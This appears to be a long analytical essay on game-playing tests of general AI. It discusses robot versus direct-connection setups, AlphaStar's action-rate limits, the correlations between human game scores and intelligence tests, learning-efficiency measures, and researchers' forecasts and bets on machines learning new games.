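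This challenge requires a robot to handle the joystick and work out the game without the guides and recordings that exist for famous games. Combining these tasks suits Carmack's purpose, because a robot that fails at any of them isn't a full embodied AGI. It works less well as a test of intelligence, because a robot that drops the joystick can't show whether it could have learned the game.

A robot also makes hidden access to the game much less likely. Researchers who connect an agent through software can easily give it more information than the picture on the screen. Keen Technologies mentions this in its slides as a drawback of Pokémon and Minecraft, where scrolling maps and 3D worlds tempt people to look at the game's internal data. A camera in front of an ordinary television can't read the game's memory, and spectators can check the set-up by looking at it.

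But testers can get most of this protection without a robot. If a console sends out only picture and sound and accepts only controller signals, the agent cannot read its internal data. ZETA's developers connected their agent to an Xbox in roughly this way. An agent that uses a robot can still receive help, such as the reward tags in Physical Atari. With either setup, testers cannot tell from the connection what an agent learned before the test.

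Carmack argues that "reality is not a turn based game", so Keen Technologies has the game keep running and call on the agent, instead of waiting for it. When a robot plays on an unmodified console, researchers can't make the game wait, although the robot could press the pause button, as a person can.

Using a robot does not by itself limit an agent to human speed, so the test would still need rules about speed. Motors limit how fast the agent can act, but a builder could mount a small electromagnetic plunger over every button and press combinations that no person could manage.

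The way perception and action depend on each other is harder to imitate in software. An agent with a robot has to learn how its commands move the stick and allow for a delay that varies between movements, and it has to do both from imperfect images. For the Atari methods that fail under delay, Keen Technologies wanted "a robust fix for this, not just a matching delay". An agent adjusted to one delay would presumably have trouble again whenever the delay changed.

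### The case against a robot

Some people with severe motor impairments play video games with adapted controllers, such as large switches that they press with their heads or sticks that they move with their mouths. These controllers send the game the same kinds of signal as a standard one. Nobody would conclude that a person who has difficulty with a standard gamepad can't understand the game. It seems inconsistent to conclude this about an agent with a bad robot hand, when a direct connection would serve much the same purpose as an adapted controller. The comparison has a limit, because a person with an adapted controller still has to play in real time.

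Adams and colleagues allow for something similar in their road map. They write that vision and fine-motor control should be "finessed in some of our scenarios", with a simplified substitute or even a human assistant handling them. In their high-school scenario, for example, the agent receives a symbolic description of the classroom and doesn't have to process video or balance a body.

This supports the case against a robot only in part. Adams and colleagues treat vision and motor control as relevant, calling them "lower-level aspects of general intelligence", but want to postpone them so that other research can go ahead. Their game scenario doesn't postpone vision, since they value the scenario partly as a test of computer vision. But they describe video games as a "standard, easily accessible, situated embodiment", which suggests that the character on the screen and the uniform controls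 can serve as the agent's body.

They also complain that nearly every AI project with a body has built a unique one that other researchers can't reproduce. Two laboratories with different robot hands wouldn't be running the same test. RoboCup, a robot football competition, avoided this in some of its leagues by giving every team the same commercial robot and letting them change only the software. A robot version of the game test would probably need the same rule. Even then, two machines of the same design can differ enough to spoil an agent's timing, as Javed and colleagues found with Pong.

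A robot also makes it harder to run the test many times. Lehman and Miikkulainen wanted a test that researchers could automate and repeat thousands of times during development. A robot can't play faster than real time, and each one can play only one game at a time.

### Human limits without a robot

Testers could instead keep the direct connection and limit the agent to what a person can do. Lehman and Miikkulainen, who favour a direct connection, mention limiting the agent's reaction time to that of humans. Testers could also limit how many inputs the agent makes and how much of the game it sees at once.

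DeepMind's experience with StarCraft II shows that such limits are harder to set than they seem. In this strategy game, each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army. Only part of the map fits on the screen, so people spend time and attention moving the camera. In December 2018 DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. AlphaStar received a list of all visible units on the whole map, so it didn't have to move the camera, and it gave its commands without a mouse.

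DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reported that the agent averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for the player MaNa and 678 for the player TLO. The agent's average delay between observing and acting was 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won because of better decisions, not its click rate, reactions or view of the map. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that the agent's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

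Those bursts were the main problem. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, went through the recorded matches to see what each player was doing at top speed. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's five-second peak was lower than MaNa's, at 495 actions per minute against 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and a building, mostly without giving orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in a battle, with actions that needed precise timing.

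In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found nobody who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 actions per minute in combat, and one player won with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more, with perfect accuracy, in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics believed.

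Pietikäinen, a critic quoted by Boing Boing, suggested that DeepMind might have had to loosen AlphaStar's limit on actions because AlphaStar first learned from recordings of people, who click far more than necessary. If it had picked up this habit, a strict limit would have left it too few useful actions. This is a guess, but it fits a known weakness of behaviour cloning, which copies people's pointless actions along with their good ones.

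### What the camera version showed

DeepMind also trained a version of AlphaStar that had to move the camera. In DeepMind's internal ratings it was almost as strong as a new version with the full view, but MaNa beat a prototype of it in a public match.

The internal ratings came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, which presumably had much the same speed. They are decent evidence that the camera did little to weaken the agent, but they don't measure how much its speed had helped against people. MaNa's win is also hard to interpret, because it was a single match in which several things had changed. Korzekwa suggests that the agent may have struggled with the camera, that it may have needed more training (it had about half as much as the versions that beat MaNa), or that MaNa may have found a weakness that had been there all along. He mainly suspected the first two.

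In October 2019 DeepMind presented a version with the camera and a stricter limit of 22 agent actions in any five seconds. That is 264 per minute, but one agent action can select units, choose an ability and set a target, which the game may count as three actions. The limit therefore allows bursts of up to 792 actions per minute as the game counts them. Rock Paper Shotgun reports that DeepMind also limited the rate over longer periods.

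This version ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official servers. Wünsch said that its control "doesn't feel superhuman", though he had helped DeepMind set the limits and co-wrote the scientific paper. The agent still received a list of units instead of a picture, so it was far from controller-only play.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, includes an experiment with different limits on the agent's action rate. Stricter limits made the agent considerably worse, as one would expect. Looser limits also made it worse, possibly because it spent its training perfecting small battles and learned fewer strategies. A speed limit can therefore change what an agent learns as well as how fast it plays.

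A good set of limits would have to cover short bursts, delay and precision, most of which averages alone would miss. Testers could measure all three in people playing the same games, then add similar delays and timing errors to the agent's inputs. They could also limit the field of view by blurring the picture except around a point the agent chooses, since people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze. This would be fairly close to human conditions and would avoid the need for motors, which can break.

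### Elon Musk's League of Legends match

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match in which Grok 5, the next model from his company xAI, would play the team battle game League of Legends against the best human team in 2026. Under his conditions, as quoted by GameRevolution, the model could "only look at the monitor with a camera", seeing no more than a person with 20/20 vision, and could react and click no faster than a human.

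T1, the reigning world champions, accepted. A co-founder of Riot Games, the game's developer, replied "let's discuss". Sheep Esports found that most people in professional gaming expected T1 to win easily.

Musk's conditions require a camera but no robot, so Grok 5 could have sent its clicks directly to the computer as signals. The term "click rate" is ambiguous, as it was in the AlphaStar dispute, because it could mean the average rate or the rate in a short burst. A camera that captures the whole monitor with 20/20 sharpness would take in more at once than a person does.

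According to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*, Musk also claimed that Grok 5 was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. A win over T1 would have been very impressive but poor evidence for that claim, because League of Legends is one of the most popular games in the world and nothing in the conditions prevented xAI from training the model on it for months.

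The match apparently hasn't taken place. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026 but was still unreleased on 7 December. On 10 November, Musk had suggested it might need another two or three months, which would push the release into 2027. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that even the earlier Grok 4.8 was still in training at that point.

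### An experiment that separates the factors

Testers could measure how much of a poor score comes from the robot rather than the agent by running one agent on one set of unseen games, all in real time. The agent would get either exact frames or a camera picture, and act through either signals or a robot. In three further conditions, it would get exact frames and send signals, but with an artificial delay equal to that of the camera, the robot, or both.

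Each condition should start with a fresh copy of the agent and allow the same amount of practice, because moving one trained agent between conditions would mostly measure how well it adapts to new equipment. Being able to start fresh is an advantage of testing software, since a person would remember the games from the previous condition.

All the numbers in this table are invented. A score of 100 means the agent plays as well as a typical person. The longest delay is close to the one Javed and colleagues measured on their robot.

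| Input | Output | Delay from the equipment | Artificial delay | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | Signals | None | None | 80 |
| Frames | Signals | None | 50 ms | 77 |
| Frames | Signals | None | 110 ms | 72 |
| Frames | Signals | None | 160 ms | 68 |
| Camera | Signals | 50 ms | None | 72 |
| Frames | Robot | 110 ms | None | 58 |
| Camera | Robot | 160 ms | None | 47 |

The agent loses 33 points between the first row and the last. Comparing rows with the same delay shows where the points went.

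| Comparison | Points lost | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No delay and 160 ms of artificial delay | 80 − 68 = 12 | Delay alone |
| Camera and 50 ms of artificial delay | 77 − 72 = 5 | A worse picture |
| Robot and 110 ms of artificial delay | 72 − 58 = 14 | Uneven or inaccurate movements |
| Whole loss minus the three above | 33 − 31 = 2 | Camera and robot making each other's problems worse |

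This agent learned the games fairly well, and most of its losses came from delay and inaccurate movements, but the score of 47 alone would suggest that it played at less than half the human level. If a second agent scored 25 with frames and signals and 20 with the camera and robot, the equipment would explain very little of its low score, and better motors wouldn't help much.

The testers should look separately at turn-based games. Delay should not lower scores in these games, so if the agent scores worse with a robot than with a direct connection, it is probably pressing the wrong buttons. They could also have a person play through the robot, using a keypad that sends commands to its motors. If someone who normally scores 100 gets only 60 that way, 58 is a good score for an agent using the same robot.

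Small differences would take many runs to measure. Suppose the scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten runs per condition, the standard error of a difference between two conditions is

10 × √(2/10) ≈ 4.5 points

That is enough to detect the 14 points for inaccurate movements, but not the 5 points for a worse picture. Fifty runs per condition would reduce the standard error to 2 points. If each run lasted five and a half hours, as in Physical Atari, the two robot conditions would take 550 hours per game, or about 23 days on one robot. The 2-point remainder depends on the scores from six of the seven conditions, so detecting it would take even more runs.

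Part of the equipment already exists. Keen Technologies' slides show both the robot with three servos and a circuit board that sends signals directly through the joystick connector. Both can work with the same camera. The slides give no scores for either, so they don't show how much the robot lowered the agent's scores.

### What each result implies about the other form

An agent that fails with a direct connection in real time will almost certainly fail with a robot too, because the robot adds difficulties and removes none. So it makes sense to run the direct test first and build robots only for agents that pass it. An agent could fail the direct test but pass with a robot if the software limits in the direct test are stricter than the robot's physical limits, for example if they impose a longer delay.

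Failure with a robot is very weak evidence that an agent would fail with a direct connection. Testers can find out whether the agent understood the game only by running the direct version too. If it passes that version, its problem with the robot lies in the picture, the delay or the movements.

Whether that problem counts against general intelligence depends on the definition. Adams and colleagues include physical skills and tool use in their list of human abilities, so an agent that can't control a body doesn't meet their full standard. But operating a joystick requires only a small part of those skills, and a robot with preset stick positions needs even less. The coffee-making scenario would be a better test of manual ability.

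GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal in the direct test included nearly 22 hours of pauses, so it gives almost no reason to expect that the model could play an action game with a robot. An agent that passed the direct test in real time, with human-like delays and timing errors, would have a much better chance. If it then failed with a robot, engineers could reasonably check the camera and motors first.

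An agent that passes with a robot would very probably pass with a direct connection too, given some time to adjust. A Pong agent that has learned to stop its paddle early to allow for slow motors would at first stop too soon without the delay. This also assumes that the robot version gave the agent no extra help. If tags on the screen reported every reward, passing wouldn't show that the agent could manage without them, with or without the robot.

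## What human players' results say about what a game score measures

Even if testers can separate an agent's ability from the effects of its equipment, they still need to know what kind of ability it is. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, which for the game test is general intelligence. The most direct evidence comes from people, because psychologists can give the same person both games and intelligence tests.

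### Game scores and intelligence tests

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if one uses words and the other shapes. Psychologists call what these scores have in common the general factor of intelligence. Quiroga, Escorial and colleagues (2015), in *Can we reliably measure the general factor of intelligence*, looked for the same factor in people's scores on commercial video games. They had 188 university students play twelve games in a laboratory and take eleven intelligence tests, then estimated one general factor from the games and another from the tests. The correlation between the two factors was 0.93, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

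The choice of games makes this less surprising. Kokkinakis, Cowling and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence* that the "brain training" games in that experiment resemble more playful versions of intelligence tests.

Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues then tried other kinds of games. In *Intelligence and video games* (2019), they gave 134 students six tests and ten games, including shooters, sports games and a platform game. Over 90% of the students were unfamiliar with the games. The correlation between the two factors fell to 0.79, which is still high.

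Both figures describe factors estimated from many scores, which removes much of the chance variation in any one game or test. For a single game and a single test, this kind of model predicts a lower correlation:

correlation = game's loading × 0.79 × test's loading

A loading is the correlation between one score and its factor. With loadings of 0.6 for the game and 0.7 for the test, the predicted correlation between the two is about 0.33. The actual correlations between the ten games and a test of abstract reasoning ranged from 0.19 to 0.60. One game is therefore a poor measure of a person's intelligence and a varied set is a much better one, which supports testing AGI on many games.

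However, Quiroga and colleagues reviewed more than thirty games, excluded those in which vocabulary or memory played a major role, and avoided those that mainly require dexterity. They also wanted moderately complex games that keep presenting different problems. The 0.79 applies to games like these, and a test that allows any game would include many that they rejected.

Kokkinakis and colleagues studied League of Legends, a very popular game that wasn't picked for its resemblance to a test. They compared 56 experienced players' online rank with their score on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The correlation was 0.44, with an uncertainty range of 0.24 to 0.60, so reasoning ability accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in rank. Practice explained little. In separate data on more than 17,000 players, the correlation between matches played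 and rating was only 0.02 once players had settled at a fairly stable level.

Quiroga's group suggests that the aggressive content of League of Legends may have lowered the correlation, or that a rating based on wins and losses is too coarse. A simpler explanation is that Kokkinakis and colleagues used one game and one reasoning test, and that each match result also depended on four teammates. Their correlation of 0.44 is well within the range for single games in the 2019 experiment.

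Kokkinakis and colleagues also compared age groups. Players aged 22 to 27 had the highest ratings in League of Legends and Dota 2, and raw scores on fluid intelligence tests peak at about the same age. But in two shooters, teenagers and players up to 21 did at least as well as those aged 22 to 27. This fits the idea that the two strategy-heavy games draw more on reasoning, but it is weak evidence because each age group contained different people and older players may have less free time.

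Researchers also define experts differently. *Visuospatial working memory and attention control make the difference*, a comparison of League of Legends experts, regular players and non-players, notes that earlier studies of the game used quite different criteria. That makes their results hard to combine. Still, the experiments together are decent evidence that a varied set of well-chosen games measures something close to general intelligence in young adults, mostly students.

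### The same score by another route

The correlations might not hold for machines. Quiroga's group cites Lim and Furnham, who found a correlation of 0.61 between how fast people finished four levels of Portal and how well they did on a standard reasoning test. GPT-6 Astra has finished all of Portal, but nobody could infer its intelligence from how long it took.

A correlation among people describes differences within one species. People have similar brains and senses, so when one person does better at an unfamiliar puzzle, the reason is often better reasoning. Speed at mental arithmetic is probably also related to intelligence among people, but nobody concludes that a pocket calculator is more intelligent than a person because it calculates faster.

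Intelligence researchers argue that the surface features of a task don't matter as long as it requires the right mental processes. It seems reasonable to assume that a game requires those processes of people, but a machine may be able to score well without them. OLETS, for example, did well on secret games by searching through a simulator, without learning anything between plays.

Comparisons among machines are more relevant. Models' rankings on AI GameStore, for example, closely match their rankings on a general index of AI ability. But developers built those models in similar ways, and agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either one measures intelligence.

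Another approach is to change the task after the agent has succeeded. In *Frostbite*, an Atari game, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, conjecture that a competent player could switch to a different goal, such as collecting as many fish as possible or losing as quickly as possible, with little or no further learning. An agent that has learned only which actions earn points would have to start again, even if it had matched the person's score.

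*PotARCin* (2026) applies a similar idea to ARC-AGI-1, a set of static puzzles that leading models have nearly solved. It tests whether a model that has worked out a puzzle's rule can also use it in closely related tasks. Game testers could easily do the same by asking an agent that has finished a level to finish it again without touching any coins.

### What is familiar in a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on prior knowledge when they play a new game. In their game, the player climbs ladders, takes a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink enemy. They made versions that hid or changed this information. For each version, they recruited 120 new people online and told them only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys.

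| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders work only with an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above with empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
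| Objects are hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The researchers had given players no instructions about the goal, but people could tell what to do from the picture of a key.

The last version took players about 11 times as long as the original. Many gave up, and the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. If the average leaves out those who quit, it probably understates the difficulty. Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys had a much smaller effect, raising the time to about three minutes.

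Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learner on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. People finished the small game in about 3,000 inputs with the original pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The learner needed about 4 million in both cases. In further tests, it slowed down only when platforms and ladders no longer looked alike. Both people and the learner could finish the game, but only the people used what they knew about the world.

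An unseen game is therefore only partly new to human players, who don't know its rules and levels but already recognize ladders, keys and enemies. A model trained on text and pictures from the internet has also learned what keys are for, even if its training data included no guides to the game.

To find out how much of a score comes from recognising familiar things, testers could run each game with its normal pictures and again with plain blocks, using a fresh copy of the agent each time. People took about 2.4 times as long with blocks. An agent that took ten times as long would be relying more on familiar pictures than people do, even if it did as well as people on the normal version.

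Familiarity can also mislead players. In another game by Dubey and colleagues, a robot stands near a princess, and there are rewards hidden in the empty space. Thirty people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. A tester who judged intelligence by score alone would rank the program above the people.

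### Fifteen minutes with an Atari game

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) recorded how people learn four Atari games they hadn't played before. The 127 participants knew which keys to use but had to work out the rest. Within 15 minutes, they reached the level of DeepMind's professional games tester in three of the four. They took only a few minutes to pass the score that a deep reinforcement learner had reached after 115 hours.

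The comparison with the tester somewhat favors the participants, because the researchers plotted each participant's best score so far, while the tester's figure was an average over about 20 rounds. This difference in scoring is far too small to explain the gap between minutes and 115 hours.

The researchers also blurred the birds, fish and other creatures in Frostbite, so players could see that objects were there but not what they were. The blurring made no significant difference, unlike the plain blocks in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues. Players averaged 356 points in their first round with normal pictures and 417 with blurred ones.

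The two results conflict less than they appear to. Keys and spikes in the platform game do what people expect, but birds in Frostbite push the player around, which people wouldn't expect from real birds. The blurring also left the water, ice floes and igloo clear. First-round scores varied so much that the Frostbite experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Information about the rules helped a lot more. People who read the original manual averaged 1,848 points in their first round, and people who watched someone else play averaged 1,144. This is a good reason to separate results for models that receive written rules from results for models that have to discover the rules.

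### An agent that builds theories

People might learn this fast because they form a theory of how a game works and use it to plan. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* by building an agent called EMPA and comparing it with 300 people on 90 small games. The games were all written in VGDL, the language of the General Video Game AI competition. Everything on the screen was a plain coloured block, and the colours changed from person to person.

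EMPA considers many possible sets of rules and updates their probabilities as it plays:

P(rules | what happened) ∝ P(what happened | rules) × P(rules)

Suppose EMPA assigns equal probability to yellow blocks being deadly or harmless, then touches one and dies. That outcome is impossible under the "harmless" theory, so the theory's probability drops to zero and EMPA avoids yellow blocks from then on. Ordinary reinforcement learners in the experiment often touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before they learned to avoid them.

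EMPA explores by causing collisions between kinds of objects it hasn't yet seen touch. It then uses its most probable theory of the game as a simulator to search for a winning sequence of actions. Unlike OLETS, it has to build the simulator itself.

EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human level on 79 of the 90 games. That is a wide range, but the standard deep reinforcement learner in the comparison was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games.

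EMPA also had considerable help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and its games paused until it acted, while the human players' games kept running. Its theories used a subset of the language the games were written in, so the correct theory was nearly always among the possibilities it considered.

In a comment on Rohin Shah's newsletter *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, a critic objected that EMPA depends on hard-coded knowledge and fits its makers' own collection of games. The critic also said the method wouldn't work on the competition's games. That goes too far, since 17 of the 27 basic designs came from the competition. Shah agreed that human-level results required a lot of built-in knowledge at the time, but he expected later systems to need less. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 support his expectation, because general-purpose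 models learned the rules of unfamiliar games in few actions without a specially built theory language.

EMPA is good evidence that building and testing theories is enough for fast learning in simple games, though it doesn't prove that every fast learner works this way.

### Which human abilities games can test

Even a valid measure of learning and planning may cover only part of general intelligence. Adams and colleagues list 14 areas of human ability, each with several examples, but don't mark which ones video games test. The table is a rough attempt to mark them.

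| Area | A broad set of games can test | Only with a robot | Mostly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sight, hearing | Touch, sense of body position | Smell, taste |
| Memory | Facts, past events, practised skills | – | – |
| Attention | Watching and listening | – | Attention to people in the room |
| Social interaction | Cooperation, competition | – | Appropriate behaviour, lasting relationships |
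| Planning | Tactics, strategy | – | Most social planning |
| Motivation | Setting subgoals, waiting for a larger reward | – | Altruism |
| Actuation | Navigation in a virtual world | Physical skills, use of real tools | – |
| Reasoning | Induction, deduction, cause and effect | – | – |
| Communication | Reading text, pictures and diagrams | Gestures | Long conversations, making music |
| Learning | Experiment, reward | – | Learning through dialogue |
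| Emotion | Recognising a character's feelings | – | Expressing and controlling emotion |
| Modelling self and others | Predicting an opponent | – | Most self-awareness |
| Building and creation | Virtual construction, new concepts | Building with real objects | Verbal invention |
| Quantitative ability | Counting, simple sums, comparisons | Measuring with real tools | – |

Adams and colleagues write that a scenario's tasks must together cover all the areas. Games involve every area, but only because the areas are so broad. An agent could pass "actuation" by walking around a virtual building and still be unable to pick up a cup.

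The first column also describes what games can test, and a particular set of games may test less. A story game doesn't measure emotional understanding if the player can skip the dialogue and still win. Few of the AI GameStore games needed much memory, according to their makers' own ratings.

A robot with preset stick positions would test almost none of the abilities in the robot column. To test touch and tool use properly, the robot would have to feel the controller and pick it up itself.

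Some of these gaps are more serious than others. Someone who loses their sense of smell is no less intelligent, so leaving out smell and taste does little harm to a test of intelligence. It matters much more that games rarely require a long conversation or tact, because many jobs do. Adams and colleagues call their list tentative and doubt that it is either necessary or sufficient, so it is more useful for finding gaps like these than for calculating a percentage.

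### Final skill or speed of learning

A score can record how well an agent ends up playing or how quickly it learned to play that well. François Chollet, who created the first ARC puzzles, argues for the second measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he observes that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, including a video game, with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so the skill reflects what they put in. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. If two systems reach the same skill over the same range of tasks, the one that needed less experience and less prior knowledge is more intelligent.

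The human-normalised score for Atari games ignores this, since it gives full credit to an agent that has practised for decades. Tsividis and colleagues instead multiply progress by speed:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005, while one who needs 100,000 steps scores 0.00005. If the step count stops at the last completed level, a player who completes two levels in 200 steps and never completes another scores 0.4 × 2/200 = 0.004, nearly as much as the player who completed all five in 1,000 steps.

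Prior knowledge is even harder to count than steps. Chollet designed ARC around knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with. By that standard, a game made of coloured blocks is a better test than one full of ladders and keys, which gives adults an unfair advantage. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a blog post, questions whether an AI needs human-like prior knowledge and whether "priors" are a good description of how human minds work.

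Some also object to defining intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built on the definition may instead measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Testing on many kinds of games, rather than many games of one kind, would reduce that risk.

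Final skill also matters in practice. An employer mostly cares whether a system can do the work, and developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, so even a slow learner needs to be trained only once. This argument is strong when the task stays the same but much weaker for new tasks, and handling new tasks is the reason for wanting general intelligence.

In people, the two quantities are hard to separate. In 1989, Rabbitt and colleagues published a study of learning in Space Fortress, a game that psychologists had designed. According to Quiroga and colleagues, the correlation between game scores and intelligence test scores rose from 0.28 to 0.68 over the sessions. Everyone had a similar chance to practise, so the people who learned faster ended up with better scores. A score from a player's first few minutes may therefore measure intelligence less well than a later score, at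 least in a complex game, which is a problem for tests that last only two minutes.

Machines can get anywhere from hours to decades of practice, so their final scores don't show how quickly they learned. Testers could report both final skill and learning speed by publishing scores after 15 minutes, two hours and 20 hours of play, alongside the scores of people who were also new to the game.

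## Forecasts and bets on machines playing a new game

Several groups have written down a version of the game test and made dated forecasts about it. These forecasts record what people thought would count as a pass before they knew the results, though they don't show what machines can do. AI researchers have answered a survey question about the test three times, two AI commentators have made a bet that includes it, and a forecasting site has a long-running question that depends partly on one Atari game.

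### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. Each estimated dates for only some of the survey's 32 milestones. One milestone requires an AI system to play "a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones", at about the level of a human novice. The system has less than ten minutes of game time to learn the game but may train on other games beforehand.

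Forty-four researchers gave dates for the random-game task. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% at 12.4 years after the survey, or late 2028.

| Task in the 2016 survey | Number of answers | Median wait in years | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 39 | 3 | 2019 |
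| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 24 | 6 | 2022 |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 33 | 6.6 | 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 38 | 8.8 | 2025 |
| Match a novice at a random game after 10 minutes | 44 | 12.4 | 2028 |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they have had | 42 | 17.6 | 2034 |

The researchers expected machines to beat the best StarCraft players about six years before matching a beginner at a random game. AlphaGo had beaten a Go champion shortly before the survey, but they put Go last because the survey's version limits the machine to as much practice as a human gets. They evidently thought learning quickly would be harder for machines than playing well.

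Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which later compared these forecasts with what happened, gives 2026 for the random game and marks it as not yet achieved. The earlier date probably comes from taking the median of the individual answers instead of averaging the curves.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report two repeats of the survey, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The wording of the random-game task stayed the same. In 2023, each task received about 250 estimates, and respondents gave the random game at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033. It came 25th of 39 tasks in order of expected date, just after folding laundry.

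It is hard to tell whether the expected date changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The article shows the two medians only as points on a chart, but it gives figures for the respondents who had to name the year in which a task would reach a given probability. Their estimates for the random game were about 2.4 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, with an uncertainty range from 6.3 years earlier to 1.5 years later. The 2023 survey appears to be the latest in the series.

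The answers also depend on how the question is framed. Half of the respondents named a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each year. In 2023, for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first method gave a median wait of 17 years and the second gave 34. Given an effect this large, a difference of two or three years in the random-game forecast means very little.

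According to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, AI progressed faster than the surveyed researchers had expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Lack of interest may explain part of the delay in games. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chooses to. But scorers mostly see what laboratories chose to do, and after 2019 many laboratories moved on to language models.

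Whether a result fulfills a forecast can also depend on small details of wording. AlphaStar reached a very high level at StarCraft II in 2019, well ahead of the forecast, but it received a list of units instead of the video of the screen that the survey's task requires.

### The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms of a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage on ten tasks. Marcus is a prominent critic of current AI methods, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027.

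In the game task, a system has minutes to hours to learn the basics of nearly any game that is new to it, and must also solve original puzzles set in that game's world. Marcus and Brundage describe four of their ten tasks, apparently including this one, as things one might expect of ordinary adults. That seems to overestimate ordinary adults, many of whom would give up on a difficult strategy game long before mastering the basics.

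Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so on money alone he would need to be about 91% confident of winning (20,000 / 22,000) for the bet to be worth taking. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever the result, which decides only who chooses the charities. In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

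The bet is still open, and its result may be weak evidence of how well AI plays games. Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. To win, Brundage needs AI to do at least one of these three even if it does the other seven, and at least two if it fails the game task.

A panel of judges will decide, and the terms give it a lot of freedom. A task counts if it is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. Developers may partly adapt a system to a task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems.

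### The Metaculus question

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus when a single system would pass four tests. Three of them use language or mathematics: a weak form of the Turing test, a set of sentences in which a pronoun's meaning depends on common sense, and the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

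The fourth is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game at which the early deep Q-network failed. Under the terms reproduced by Our World in Data (2023), the system must learn the game from "visual inputs and standard controls" and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. It must also be "unified", so it should be able to explain its exam answers or report its progress while playing. This rules out a bundle of separate programs, the "big switch statement" that worried Adams and colleagues.

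The Metaculus forecast has moved much more than the one in the surveys. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported an estimate of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the estimate from early 2020. The median was still 2026 in February 2025, but it had moved to April 2027 by September and to 17 October 2027 by the end of October.

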